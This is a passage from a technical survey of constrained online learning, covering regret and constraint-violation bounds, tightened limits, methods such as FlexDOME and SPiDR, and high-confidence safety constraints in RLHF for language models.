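| 6,001 to 9,000 | reward 0, net cost -1 | reward 0, net cost +1 | reward 0, net cost +1 |

Suppose the learner plays B for the first 3,000 rounds and A for the rest. The price is 0 for the first 6,000 rounds and then stays at its ceiling of 1. The learner collects 6,000 in reward and loses 3,000 for overspending, for a score of 3,000. The safe action would also have scored 3,000, all of it from savings in the last third, and A or B alone would have scored 0, so the learner's regret is zero.

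The price player has no regret either, since its price was at the ceiling whenever the learner overspent. Yet the learner ends 3,000 over the limit. In its total regret, the gains from switching between A and B in the first 6,000 rounds offset the losses in the last 3,000. Over those last rounds alone, it scores -3,000 while the safe action would score +3,000, a regret of 6,000.

Bernasconi and colleagues therefore require low regret over every stretch of consecutive rounds, a property called *weak adaptivity*. They extend an approach that Castiglioni, Celli and Christian Kroer used in 2023 for advertisers with one budget and one return-on-investment target. The 2022 framework instead switched to a recovery phase in which the learner only reduced its violation, but the learner had to know δ to choose when to start that phase. If rewards and costs come from a fixed distribution, a proof does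 not need weak adaptivity, because the players face the same game on average in every round.

### How the price limits itself

Weak adaptivity also keeps the price bounded without a ceiling. With one constraint, the price update is

new price = old price + s × g_t, never below zero, with s = 1/(800R).

Here R is the larger of the learner's regret bound over any stretch of rounds and an allowance for random variation. Both are of order √T up to logarithmic factors, and neither depends on δ. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that with high probability the Lagrange multiplier never exceeds 13/δ.

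To see why, suppose the price climbs from 2/δ to 12/δ. During the climb, the strictly feasible mix would score at least 2 per round, because it saves δ at a price of at least 2/δ. The learner earns at most 1 per round in reward. It also has to overspend for the price to rise, and the proof shows that it pays at least 1/(2sδ²) for this in total. It therefore falls behind the strictly feasible mix by more than

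1/(2sδ²) = 400R/δ².

But its regret over these rounds can be at most R times the square of the largest possible score. That score is about 14/δ, so the limit is about 196R/δ². Random variation adds too little to close the gap, and the climb is therefore impossible. Because both quantities contain 1/δ², the same step size s works for every margin.

Total overspending is at most the final price divided by s, a bound of order √T/δ. When rewards and costs come from a fixed distribution, regret is of order √T/δ². With m constraints, both bounds grow by a factor of m². The constants are so large that, even with one constraint, a margin of 0.5 and a 5% chance of failure, the violation bound drops below the trivial bound of T only after about 200 billion rounds.

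When rewards and costs change arbitrarily, the learner can guarantee only a share δ/(1 + δ) of the reward of the best fixed action chosen without regard to the constraints, minus a term of order √T/δ². This share is one third when the margin δ is 0.5 and about 9% when it is 0.1. No learner whose violation grows more slowly than T can guarantee a larger share.

The proof of this limit uses an action with reward 1 and net cost +1, and a safe action with no reward and net cost -δ. The learner does not know whether later rounds will let it offset much net cost, so it has to balance the two actions within the first half of the run. It can therefore play the rewarding action in only a fraction δ/(1 + δ) of those rounds. If the rewards then stop, it cannot make up the reward it missed.

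### Doing without a margin

A learner that does not use Lagrange multipliers has less need for a margin. *Beyond Primal-Dual Methods in Bandits with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2024) describes a learner that makes low estimates of costs and considers only policies that meet the limit under these estimates. The best policy normally remains among them, so the learner needs no multiplier to balance reward against cost. When costs come from a fixed distribution, its regret is of order √T without Slater's condition. The harder part of the design was weighting past observations so that the same algorithm also works when costs change arbitrarily.

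*Triple-Optimistic Learning for Stochastic Contextual Bandits with General Constraints* (Guo, Zu and Liu, 2025) presents a primal-dual method, *Optimistic³*, that achieves regret and violation of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The method applies optimism to the estimates of reward and cost, the choice of action, and the update of the dual variable in response to violation. Neither bound requires a margin or contains 1/δ. The best earlier rate for contextual bandits without a margin was T^(3/4).

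In online convex optimization with random constraints, an intermediate step came in 2020, when Xiaohan Wei, Hao Yu and Michael Neely replaced Slater's condition with the weaker assumption that bounded Lagrange multipliers exist. Yu and colleagues dropped that assumption too in 2026. After each round, their learner takes a gradient step on the loss plus price times net cost. The price comes from a running total Q_t:

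price p_t = γ_t × exp(γ_t Q_t), with γ_t of order 1/√t,

Q_(t+1) = Q_t + g_t - R_t.

The correction R_t, called a *regularizer*, replaces the margin used in earlier proofs. Large multipliers p_t make the learner's gradient steps less accurate, which adds an error of order √(p_1² + … + p_T²) to the regret bound. Yu and colleagues choose R_t so that p_t × R_t offsets the increase in this error in round t. The sum of these products over all rounds cancels the error, however large the multipliers were.

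The cancellation has a cost, because the corrections come out of the running total but not out of the real overspending:

g_1 + … + g_T = Q_(T+1) + R_1 + … + R_T.

The corrections add up to at most order √T log T. The running total can reach the same order, because the multiplier depends exponentially on that total and γ_T is of order 1/√T. Expected regret is of order √T, and the algorithm does not require the horizon in advance.

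With the published constants, the price responds slowly to overspending. Suppose the advertiser knows its costs and starts by always buying the large advertisement. With the paper's formula for γ_t and net costs of at most 0.6 in absolute value, the price after t rounds is at most exp(√t/12)/(7.2√t). It reaches 0.6 only after about 4,650 rounds, when the advertiser has overspent by about 2,800. The simpler price update with V = 100 reached the same price after an overspend of 60. A user could try a larger γ_t, but the proof would not cover it.

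The next table compares the growth rates when costs come from a fixed distribution. The figures in brackets are for a million rounds and a margin of 0.1. They leave out constants, and only the last row includes logarithms.

| Method | Role of the margin | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slivkins and colleagues | must know δ | √T/δ (10,000) | √T/δ (10,000) |
| The same, with tightening | must know δ | √T/δ² (run too short) | zero at the end |
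| The same, without a margin | none | T^(3/4) (31,600) | T^(3/4) (31,600) |
| Guo and Liu | helps if large | T^(3/4) or √T/δ² (31,600) | T^(3/4) or √T/δ² (31,600) |
| Bernasconi and colleagues | must exist | √T/δ² (100,000) | √T/δ (10,000) |
| Optimistic³ | none | √T (1,000) | √T (1,000) |
| Yu and colleagues | none | √T (1,000) | √T log T (13,800) |

Only the tightened variant brings violation to zero. The lower bound described earlier implies that, when costs are noisy, growth of about √T is close to the best possible for learners that must also work without a margin. If a margin exists, a user could add tightening to Optimistic³ or to the algorithm of Yu and colleagues, but the loss in reward would then depend on δ again.

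## When later savings may not offset violations, 2021 to 2026

Most of the guarantees so far are for cumulative violation. Positive violation is harder to reduce because savings in other rounds cannot offset it. Tightening can still remove it, but only if the tightening is at least as large as the learner's error in each round. FlexDOME, an algorithm from February 2026, tightens this way and keeps positive violation nearly constant, but its regret can grow as T^(5/6). The approach relies on averaging out noise, so it cannot protect against a limit that shifts unpredictably from round to round.

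### Why the total tightening is not enough

The basic accounting subtracts the total tightening, εT, from the learner's total overshoot. For positive violation, ε must be subtracted separately in each round. If the learner exceeds its own stricter target by e_t in round t, it exceeds the real limit by e_t - ε, or by zero if that is negative.

Suppose tightening sets the learner's target 0.03 below the real limit, and the learner overshoots that target by 300 in total over 10,000 rounds. If it overshoots by 0.03 in every round, it never exceeds the real limit. If it overshoots by 1 in 300 rounds and meets the target exactly in the rest, its positive violation is 300 × 0.97 = 291. The other 9,700 rounds are each 0.03 below the real limit, which saves 291 in total. These savings bring cumulative violation to zero but leave positive violation at 291.

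The tightening therefore has to cover the largest error the learner still makes, not its average error. A primal-dual learner that keeps swinging across the limit makes large errors throughout the run, so its tightening would have to stay large.

### A clipped constraint has no margin

One way to rule out offsetting is to *clip* the constraint, which means replacing every negative net cost with zero. In 2021, Yi and colleagues did this in Yu and Neely's virtual-queue algorithm for known, fixed constraints. They proved regret of order √T and positive violation of order T^(1/4).

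Yu and Neely's bound on cumulative violation falls from T^(1/4) to a constant if there is a margin. Yi and colleagues could not show the same for clipped violation, because a clipped constraint never satisfies Slater's condition. A point with a net cost of -0.4 has a clipped cost of 0, the same as a point exactly on the limit. In Yu and Neely's proof, a long queue shrinks because the learner could move to a point with negative net cost. Clipped costs are never negative, so the queue never shrinks.

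In their experiment, which averaged 1,000 runs of 5,000 rounds, positive violation was only slightly lower with clipping than with Yu and Neely's unclipped algorithm.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, recover part of the benefit of the margin by clipping in only one place. Each agent in a network makes its choice and then sees only part of the losses and constraints. The constraints can change arbitrarily, but the same point must satisfy all of them with a margin of δ in every round.

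After a round with violation v, the algorithm sets the multiplier to γv, where γ is a parameter that grows over time. The multiplier depends on the clipped constraint value, but the learner applies it to the unclipped value when choosing its next point. The learner's last point then has a penalty of γv², while the strictly feasible point has a penalty of at most -γδv, so the two differ by at least γ(v² + δv). If the second value were also clipped, the difference would be only γv². For a violation of 0.01 and a margin δ of 0.1, leaving it unclipped makes the difference at least 11 times as large.

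With suitable settings, the proof bounds the sum of v² + δv over all rounds by order √T, where v is the violation in a round and δ is the margin. Without a margin, this bounds only the sum of squares, so total violation can still reach T^(3/4), as it does when every violation is T^(-1/4). With a margin, total violation is at most order √T/δ, and the algorithm does not need δ as an input. For a million rounds and a margin of 0.1, ignoring constants, the margin lowers the bound on total violation from 31,600 to 10,000.

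In *Reduced Network Cumulative Constraint Violation for Distributed Bandit Convex Optimization*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2024) obtained the same improvement for agents that see only the values of the loss and constraint at two points per round. The agents estimate each function's slope from the difference between its two values.

A single learner that sees the constraints exactly no longer needs a margin to achieve a rate close to √T. Aggarwal cites a 2024 method by Abhishek Sinha and Rahul Vaze with regret of order √T and positive violation of order √T log T. All these bounds on positive violation still grow with T, and none of the methods tightens the limit.

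### How FlexDOME damps the swings

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) combines tightening with *regularization*, extra terms that keep the policy and the dual variable from oscillating. It also applies the strict count to regret, so an episode with more reward than the benchmark does not offset one with less.

FlexDOME estimates rewards, costs and transitions from past episodes, with the usual optimistic adjustments. It values each action by its reward minus price times cost, and adds a bonus for policies that choose more randomly. It then shifts probability gradually towards the actions with the highest values. The price update is

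new price = (1 - η_t τ_t) × old price + η_t × (estimated net cost + ε_t),

held between zero and 4H/δ, where H is the number of steps per episode. The step size is η_t = t^(-5/6), and τ_t = t^(-1/6) is the weight on the regularization.

For the advertiser with an ideal price of 0.6, a learner without the bonus for randomness keeps switching between the large advertisement and the free listing, and its positive violation over 10,000 rounds is about 2,400. With a bonus of weight 0.1, the best policy buys the advertisement with probability 50% at a price of 0.6 and 40% at 0.64, where the expected net cost is zero in every round.

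The factor (1 - η_t τ_t) shrinks the price a little in each episode, which makes it settle instead of circling its ideal value. But the shrinking also creates a small, permanent violation, because the price stops rising while the learner is still over the limit. It settles where

net cost + ε_t = τ_t × price.

With a weight of 0.1 and no tightening, the advertiser settles at a price of about 0.615 and exceeds the limit by 0.06 in every round. A tightening of 0.07 brings it just below the limit.

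### Why the tightening shrinks as t^(-1/6)

Zuo and colleagues bound the violation in each episode by the sum of four errors minus the tightening, or by zero if this difference is negative. The table shows how fast each error shrinks, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Source of error | Size in episode t |
|---|---|
| The starting policy and price are far from their targets | t^(-1/2) |
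| The learner moves in steps of limited accuracy | t^(-1/3) |
| The learner has to estimate rewards, costs and transitions | t^(-1/6) |
| Regularization shifts the target itself | t^(-1/6) |

The tightening also shrinks as t^(-1/6), with a constant large enough to cover the last two errors. The first two errors shrink faster, so a small part of the tightening eventually covers them. After an initial period, the tightening exceeds the total error in every episode, and positive violation stops growing. Zuo and colleagues call the result "near-constant" because their bound leaves out logarithmic factors.

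The exponent 1/6 balances two sources of error. Weaker regularization shifts the target less, but it also lets the same estimation error move the learner further from the target. If the regularization weight shrinks as t^(-a), the shift shrinks at the same rate, and the effect of estimation error shrinks as t^(-(1/4 - a/2)). The two rates are equal at a = 1/6.

By the mixing argument, the tightening adds at most Hε_t/δ to the regret in episode t. The sum of t^(-1/6) over T episodes is about 1.2 × T^(5/6), so regret can grow as T^(5/6).

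A further theorem covers the learner's final policy, which matters if someone will deploy it. After order log(1/a)/a⁴ updates with fixed settings, this policy is within order a of the best reward and has no violation. The proof assumes the learner already knows the rewards, costs and transitions, so it does not cover estimation error.

### What FlexDOME must know, and how it performed

FlexDOME needs the margin δ as an input, but not a safe policy. It uses δ to compute the upper bound on the Lagrange multiplier and the constant in the tightening. If the user enters too low a value, both the bound and the constant are larger than necessary.

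The proof bounds positive violation by the worst possible amount until the tightening falls to δ/2. The tightening shrinks as t^(-1/6), and its constant grows as 1/√δ for small margins, so the number of rounds needed to reach δ/2 grows as (1/δ^(3/2))⁶ = 1/δ⁹. Halving a small margin makes the wait about 500 times as long.

Zuo and colleagues tested the algorithm on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode. They ran 80,000 episodes and averaged five runs. At each step, the action yields one unit of either reward or a second quantity. The policy must collect at least half the maximum achievable amount of the second quantity, so the margin is about 2.5.

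For these problems, the theorem's formula gives a tightening of about 4,900 in the last episode, although no policy can collect more than 5 units. The tightening would take about 10²⁷ episodes to fall to half the margin. Zuo and colleagues multiplied the formula by 0.00001, which gives about 0.26 in the first episode and 0.05 in the last. They also divided the exploration bonuses by 1,000.

With these settings, FlexDOME's violation per episode stayed near zero and its total violation leveled off. Positive violation kept growing for a standard primal-dual learner and for a regularized method that Toshinori Kitamura and colleagues published in 2024. FlexDOME had slightly higher regret than the 2024 method when the limit was fixed. Without regularization, FlexDOME showed large swings again, as expected if tightening alone cannot contain them. A tighter constraint reduced violation further but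 increased regret.

These problems are favorable to tightening. Reward and the second quantity always add up to 5, so each unit of tightening lowers reward by one unit. The average tightening of about 0.06 therefore reduces a reward of 2.5 by little more than 2%. The experiments do not cover small margins, where the loss could be much larger.

### Other methods for CMDPs

FlexDOME's regularization builds on *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller and colleagues, 2024). The earlier method keeps the regularization weight fixed during a run and does not tighten the limit, so nothing cancels the violation that regularization causes. According to Zuo and colleagues, its regret and positive violation are both of order T^0.93, compared with T^(6/7) for the 2024 method of Kitamura and colleagues.

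Francesco Emanuele Stradi and colleagues published two results in 2025 with lower regret. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* gives regret and positive violation of order √T. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* gives constant positive violation with regret of order √T, even if an adversary chooses the losses. Its learner first searches for a strictly feasible policy, using one algorithm to reduce violation and another to pick out the constraint the current policy violates most. The search takes a constant number of episodes, so the violation during it is also constant.

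| Method | Regret (for a million episodes) | Positive violation (for a million episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | T^0.93 (380,000) | T^0.93 (380,000) |
| Kitamura and colleagues, 2024 | T^(6/7) (139,000) | T^(6/7) (139,000) |
| Stradi and colleagues, policy optimization | √T (1,000) | √T (1,000) |
| Stradi and colleagues, search for a safe policy | √T (1,000) | constant |
| FlexDOME | T^(5/6) (100,000) | nearly constant |

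The figures leave out constants and logarithms. The regret in the fourth row allows offsetting between episodes, while the other rows use the strict count. With fixed rewards, the two counts differ by at most a constant if total positive violation is constant, because a policy can earn more than the benchmark only by violating a constraint, and each unit of violation adds at most H/δ to its reward. The search method therefore has a better regret rate than FlexDOME for the same kind of violation guarantee. FlexDOME's main advantage is the theorem about the final policy, but the theorem assumes a known model.

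### Staying within the limit in every round

Some methods avoid positive violation altogether. They need more information at the start, as OptPess-LP does with its known safe policy.

*Safety in the Face of Adversity* (Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy, 2025) guarantees zero violation in every round of online convex optimization when the constraints change slowly. Its primal-dual method also achieves sublinear regret. According to Aggarwal's summary, the paper assumes that the learner sees the exact constraint after each round, starts from a known feasible action, and has a strictly feasible margin in every round.

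Slow change makes violations easier to avoid. Suppose the net cost of any action changes by at most 0.001 between rounds. An action at least 0.001 below the limit in one round is then safe in the next, so the learner could avoid all violations by tightening the latest constraint by 0.001. With a margin of 0.1, the mixing argument limits the lost reward to 1% of the reward range per round. Faster change would require more tightening, and if the change per round exceeded the margin, there might be no safe action.

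*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* gives an algorithm for linear CMDPs that starts from a known safe policy and satisfies a single constraint in every episode, with regret of order √K over K episodes. The algorithm's running time does not depend on the number of states. Earlier algorithms for linear CMDPs either violated the constraint or needed exponential time.

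In *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) assume no known safe policy and let an adversary choose the losses. Their guarantee is much weaker, with regret and cumulative violation both of order K^(3/4). Like FlexDOME, their algorithm shrinks the Lagrange multiplier slightly in each update, but it does this to keep the multiplier bounded and does not tighten the constraint limit.

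The cost of staying safe also depends on how good the known safe policy is. In *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs*, the learner mixes a known safe strategy into its choices in every round. For a fixed margin, the part of the regret that comes from the constraint is of order

√(d_1² + … + d_T²),

where d_t is the difference in loss between the safe strategy and the best one in round t. If the safe strategy loses 0.1 more per round, this is 100 for a million rounds, compared with 1,000 if it loses 1 more. The rest of the regret depends on the total loss of the best strategy. A lower bound in the same paper shows that neither part is avoidable in general.

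### When the limit moves in every round

Aggarwal proves that no learner can always keep both regret and positive violation low when it sees constraint values through noise. In the proof, the learner picks a number x between 0 and 1 and earns x. It faces one of two problems, where ±0.3 stands for a new fair coin toss in each round:

| Problem | Real net cost | What the learner observes |
|---|---|---|
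| Noisy reading | x - 0.5 | x - 0.5 ± 0.3 |
| Moving limit | x - 0.5 ± 0.3 | x - 0.5 ± 0.3 |

The observations have the same distribution in both problems, so the learner can never tell which one it faces. With a noisy reading, the best permitted choice is 0.5. With a moving limit, a choice between 0.2 and 0.8 exceeds the limit in about half the rounds, and a choice above 0.8 exceeds it in every round. The next table shows the expected results of making the same choice for 10,000 rounds.

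| Choice x | Regret with a noisy reading | Positive violation with a moving limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 3,000 | 0 |

In every row, regret plus twice the violation is 3,000. Aggarwal shows that no learner can achieve a lower sum, even one that changes its choice over time. The larger of regret and violation is therefore at least 1,000. In general, it is at least θT/3, where θ is the smaller of 0.5 and the standard deviation of the noise.

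A margin does not help here, even though the choice x = 0 is at least 0.2 below the limit in every round of both problems and the learner may know this. Aggarwal's lower bound for cumulative violation, in contrast, applies only when some problems have no margin. Tightening only moves the learner to a lower row of the table. To prevent every violation when the limit moves, the learner would have to tighten by 0.3 for the whole run, and it would then lose 0.3 per round if the limit were fixed.

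This proof relies on the learner not knowing how much of the variation is noise. For Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation, Aggarwal proves a slightly weaker bound, of order T(log log T/log T)². That proof uses two random limits with the same average and similar variation but different extremes. An action that is safe in every round has to allow for the extremes, which are hard to detect through noise. The constants are small, so with a standard deviation of 1, the bound is only about 220 for a million rounds, well below √T. For a billion rounds it is about 127,000, four times √T.

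FlexDOME's bound is consistent with these results because Zuo and colleagues measure violation by a policy's expected net cost, a fixed quantity that the learner can estimate. Aggarwal instead counts the actual excess in each round, including the part caused by a shift that the learner could not foresee. In both of Aggarwal's problems, the expected net cost is x - 0.5, so x = 0.5 has no violation by Zuo and colleagues' measure. After t rounds, the learner's estimate of the average limit is off by about 0.3/√t. If the learner stays three times that distance below its estimate, it rarely exceeds the average limit and loses only about 180 in 10,000 rounds.

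The choice of measure would also change FlexDOME's experimental results. In one set of experiments, the required amount of the second quantity varied randomly between episodes, with a mean of about 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.25. Zuo and colleagues measured violation against the mean. A policy that exactly meets the mean requirement falls short of the actual requirement by an average of about 0.5 per episode, or about 40,000 over the 80,000 episodes. Tightening the constraint by 0.05 would reduce that shortfall by only about 5%.

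## Tightened limits in training neural networks and language models, 2021 to 2026

Neural networks can handle tasks such as controlling robots and writing text, which have too many states for the tables used by most of the algorithms above. Training a network rarely meets the conditions of the theorems, so the evidence for tightening comes mainly from experiments. In simulated driving tasks, stricter constraints reduced both cost and reward. On a real race car, even a training limit of zero did not prevent violations. Researchers working on language models therefore combine tightening with a statistical test of the trained model.

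### Stricter limits in simulated navigation

Wei and colleagues tested a neural version of Triple-Q on a simulated agent that crosses a map to reach a goal. Each step in a hazardous area costs 1, and the expected cost per episode must not exceed 15. Two networks estimate future reward and cost, another chooses the actions, and the virtual queue changes every three episodes. The learner found a safe policy with high reward after about 450,000 training steps, compared with 4.5 million for WCSAC, an earlier method.

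This experiment provides little evidence about tightening. The comparison does not include an untightened version of Triple-Q, and the published settings include no value for the tightening. The theorem's formula cannot be used to calculate one, because its result grows with the numbers of states and actions, which are both infinite in this task.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, tested this more directly on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with a limit of 25 on expected cost per episode. They tried their method with budgets of 0, 5, 15 and 25. A stricter budget made little difference to the reward in most of the six velocity tasks they used, but the choice of budget clearly affected the reward in the 16 navigation tasks.

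The method constrains the expected excess over the budget, which is stricter than limiting the average cost. The table shows the effect in a task with a budget of 25, where a car drives to a goal.

| Training | Constraint | Reward | Average cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network for many budgets | average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36% |
| One network for many budgets | excess over budget | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9% |
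| Network for this budget only | average cost | 36.8 | 21.1 | 33% |
| Network for this budget only | excess over budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |

The stricter constraint reduced reward by 2% in the first pair and 18% in the second. Each unit reduction in cost lowered reward by about 0.05 in the first pair and 0.37 in the second.

Like other clipped constraints, this one cannot be satisfied with a margin, so Moghimi and Ávila Pires loosen it by a small tolerance. Without this tolerance, the Lagrange multiplier could never fall, even after the policy stopped exceeding the budget.

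The network for many budgets takes the remaining budget as an input, so a user can choose the tightening after training. In a harder driving task with three separate costs, lowering each budget from 15 to zero cut the reward from 14.15 to -0.33 and the total cost from 12.45 to 4.30, which was still above the budget of zero.

### When the simulator differs from the real robot

A robot trained in simulation can violate a limit in reality because the simulator is wrong. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, tighten the training limit to cover this difference. They train in many simulators with randomly chosen physical properties. After each action, the algorithm asks an ensemble of these simulators for the next state and measures how much their answers vary. It adds this disagreement, multiplied by a constant λ, to the cost. The policy must then satisfy

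simulated cost + λ × total disagreement ≤ limit.

The tightening is therefore larger for policies that enter situations where the simulators' predictions differ. OptPess-LP's high cost estimates have a similar effect, but they shrink as data accumulate, whereas SPiDR collects no real data during training.

As and colleagues tested the method on two real machines. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal around three obstacles. It incurred a cost equal to its kinetic energy when it hit an obstacle, and a further cost for leaving the arena. A four-legged Unitree Go1 robot had to follow speed commands, and incurred a cost of 1 for each step in which any joint came too close to its limit. The baseline used the same kind of randomized simulators without the added cost.

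SPiDR met the limit on both the car and the walking robot, while the baseline greatly exceeded it despite having met it in simulation. Neither test showed a clear loss of reward with SPiDR. It earned more on the car because the baseline often drove past the goal, and the two methods performed similarly on the robot. These results come from only five trials per policy on the car and ten on the robot.

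They also tried plain tightening on the race car, with simulated limits of 7.5 and 0. Both lowered the real cost, but neither brought it within the limit. One reason is that the primal-dual learner failed to meet a limit of 0, which leaves it no margin.

Plain tightening can also favor the wrong policy. Suppose the real limit is 10 and the car can take one of two routes:

| Route | Simulated cost | Disagreement × λ | Real cost |
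|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Sharp corner | 4 | 8 | 12 |

A limit of 7.5 in simulation rules out the safe straight route and allows the unsafe corner. With SPiDR's added cost, the corner scores 12 and the straight route scores 8, so only the straight route passes.

The result depends on λ, which As and colleagues recommend setting at first so that the added cost is about as large as the ordinary cost. The user then tests the policy on the real robot and lowers λ until the real cost is close to the limit. Only the first test is run without earlier data from the robot, and it is safe only if the initial λ is large enough.

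The safety theorem assumes that the added cost is at least as large as the error it must cover. Simulation alone cannot establish this, because the simulators may all give the same wrong result. In one simulated test, the training models left out the forces on the car's tires and the evaluation model included them. SPiDR was the only method that met the limit, but a different omission could produce a larger error.

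### A confidence bound for language models

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues published in 2023, adds a *cost model* to score how harmful each answer is, and limits the average cost.

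Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, tighten this limit to allow for statistical error. During training, the language model must satisfy

average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ limit.

The second term comes from Student's t-test. For n independent answers with standard deviation σ, the true average cost is at most the measured average plus tσ/√n, with 90% confidence when t is about 1.3. Chittepu and colleagues enlarge this allowance because training checks many versions of the model, and one of them may look safe by chance. They use

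K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n,

where B is the number of answers in a training batch and n is the number in the final safety test. They chose the factors 4 and 2 because these gave a good balance between safety and helpfulness in practice.

With 4,000 test answers, the average needs to be only 0.02 standard deviations below the limit to pass the final test. The training constraint is much stricter. Each of the four processors handled 32 answers at a time, so K is 0.97 if B is 32 and 0.50 if B counts all 128. If σ were 5, the training limit would be 2.5 to 4.8 below the real one, while the test would need a gap of only 0.1. Most of the tightening therefore allows for noise in the small training batches.

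After training, the algorithm generates answers to prompts that it set aside at the start. It releases the model only if the upper confidence bound on average cost is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the user can keep an earlier model, collect more data or choose another limit. The theorem counts this outcome as safe, although the earlier model may exceed the limit.

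The guarantee comes from the test, which an unsafe model has at most a 10% chance of passing, even if training fails badly. Tightening only makes it more likely that there is a model to release. The same guarantee no longer holds if users repeat the procedure until a model passes. If ten models are all just over the limit and each has a 10% chance of passing an independent test, the chance that at least one passes is 65%.

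### What the language model experiments found

Chittepu and colleagues compared their method with Safe RLHF on models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 trials with the smallest model and a limit of 0, every model passed the test and met the limit on a larger set of prompts. Even if the trials were independent, 30 successes would rule out failure rates above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, which barely confirms the promised maximum of 10%.

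A second experiment used Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and tested five limits, with one trial at each. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, -4 and -7 but missed -9 and -12. The tightened method met all five. Tightening may have helped meet the two strictest limits, but one trial at each is weak evidence.

The researchers also used a GPT-4-class model to compare answers to 100 new prompts. For the Llama model, it rated the tightened method's answers more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. On harmlessness, the figures were 46% and 29%. A stricter limit cannot raise the best attainable reward, so the gain in helpfulness must come from something else. It could be a difference in optimization, chance, a difference between the GPT-4-class model's ratings and the reward model's, or another factor, and the experiment does not separate these from any reward lost to tightening.

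### Which assumptions fail

The theorems usually assume that the learner can find the best policy, or one close to it, for each value of the multiplier, but gradient training of a network does not guarantee this. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents with visual input, a standard primal-dual learner stayed close to its limits, but changes in the multiplier kept it from meeting them consistently. Tighter limits also lowered reward. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) reports a much larger failure, in which a baseline's constraint cost on a parking task was around 150 late in training, although the limits were 1.5 and 2. Tightening those limits, even to 0, could not be expected to offset an error of that size.

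Delay is another source of error. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the multiplier can lag behind changes in the policy when cost estimates arrive late. A tightened limit makes the multiplier respond earlier, but it prevents violation only if the policy's cost rises by less than the tightening during the delay.

The margin may also be unknown or too small. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) varies the cost limit while a language model generates text, rather than tightening a limit during training. The Lagrange multiplier rose sharply at a limit of -4.5, and no solution existed at -5. If the real limit in that setting were -4, the margin would be at least 0.5 but less than 1, so tightening the limit by 1 would leave no solution, which a developer may discover only by trying.

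Finally, the cost model may not measure harm correctly. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticizes cost models that learn only from comparisons, because they must give one of two harmless answers a higher cost. It also gives examples of scores that differ widely from expert judgment. The cost model of Chittepu and colleagues learns only from differences between answers, so adding 10 to every score would leave its training objective unchanged. A score of 0 therefore has no fixed meaning, and the statistical test can show that the average score is below 0, but not that people would find the answers acceptable.

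The test also assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts, and it covers only the average. If scores were normally distributed with an average one standard deviation below the limit, about 16% of answers would still exceed it. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) constrains the chance that any single outcome exceeds the limit. To hold that chance to 5%, it keeps the average 4.4 standard deviations below the limit, whatever the distribution. More data cannot reduce this gap, because the gap covers variation between outcomes as well as uncertainty about their average.

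### Violation during training and after it

SPiDR and the method of Chittepu and colleagues aim to make the finished model safe. Their guarantees do not cover violations during training, which can include collisions in a simulator or harmful answers that no user sees. Triple-Q's theorem covers total violation during learning. Wei and colleagues show that this guarantee extends to a final policy that picks one of the stored training policies at random before each episode. It does not hold for the last policy alone, which developers would usually deploy. Picking at random would require storing every version of the network, which would take too much memory for a large one.

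Violations during training matter when a robot has to learn in the real world. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses a known fallback policy and a high estimate of future cost. Before each action, the algorithm adds the cost so far to the estimated cost of taking that action and then following the fallback. If the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 6, it allows an action with an estimated further cost of 3 but switches to the fallback if the estimate is 5. With high probability, every training episode is safe if the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable and the method's other assumptions hold. Like OptPess-LP, the method needs a safe policy from the start to provide this protection.
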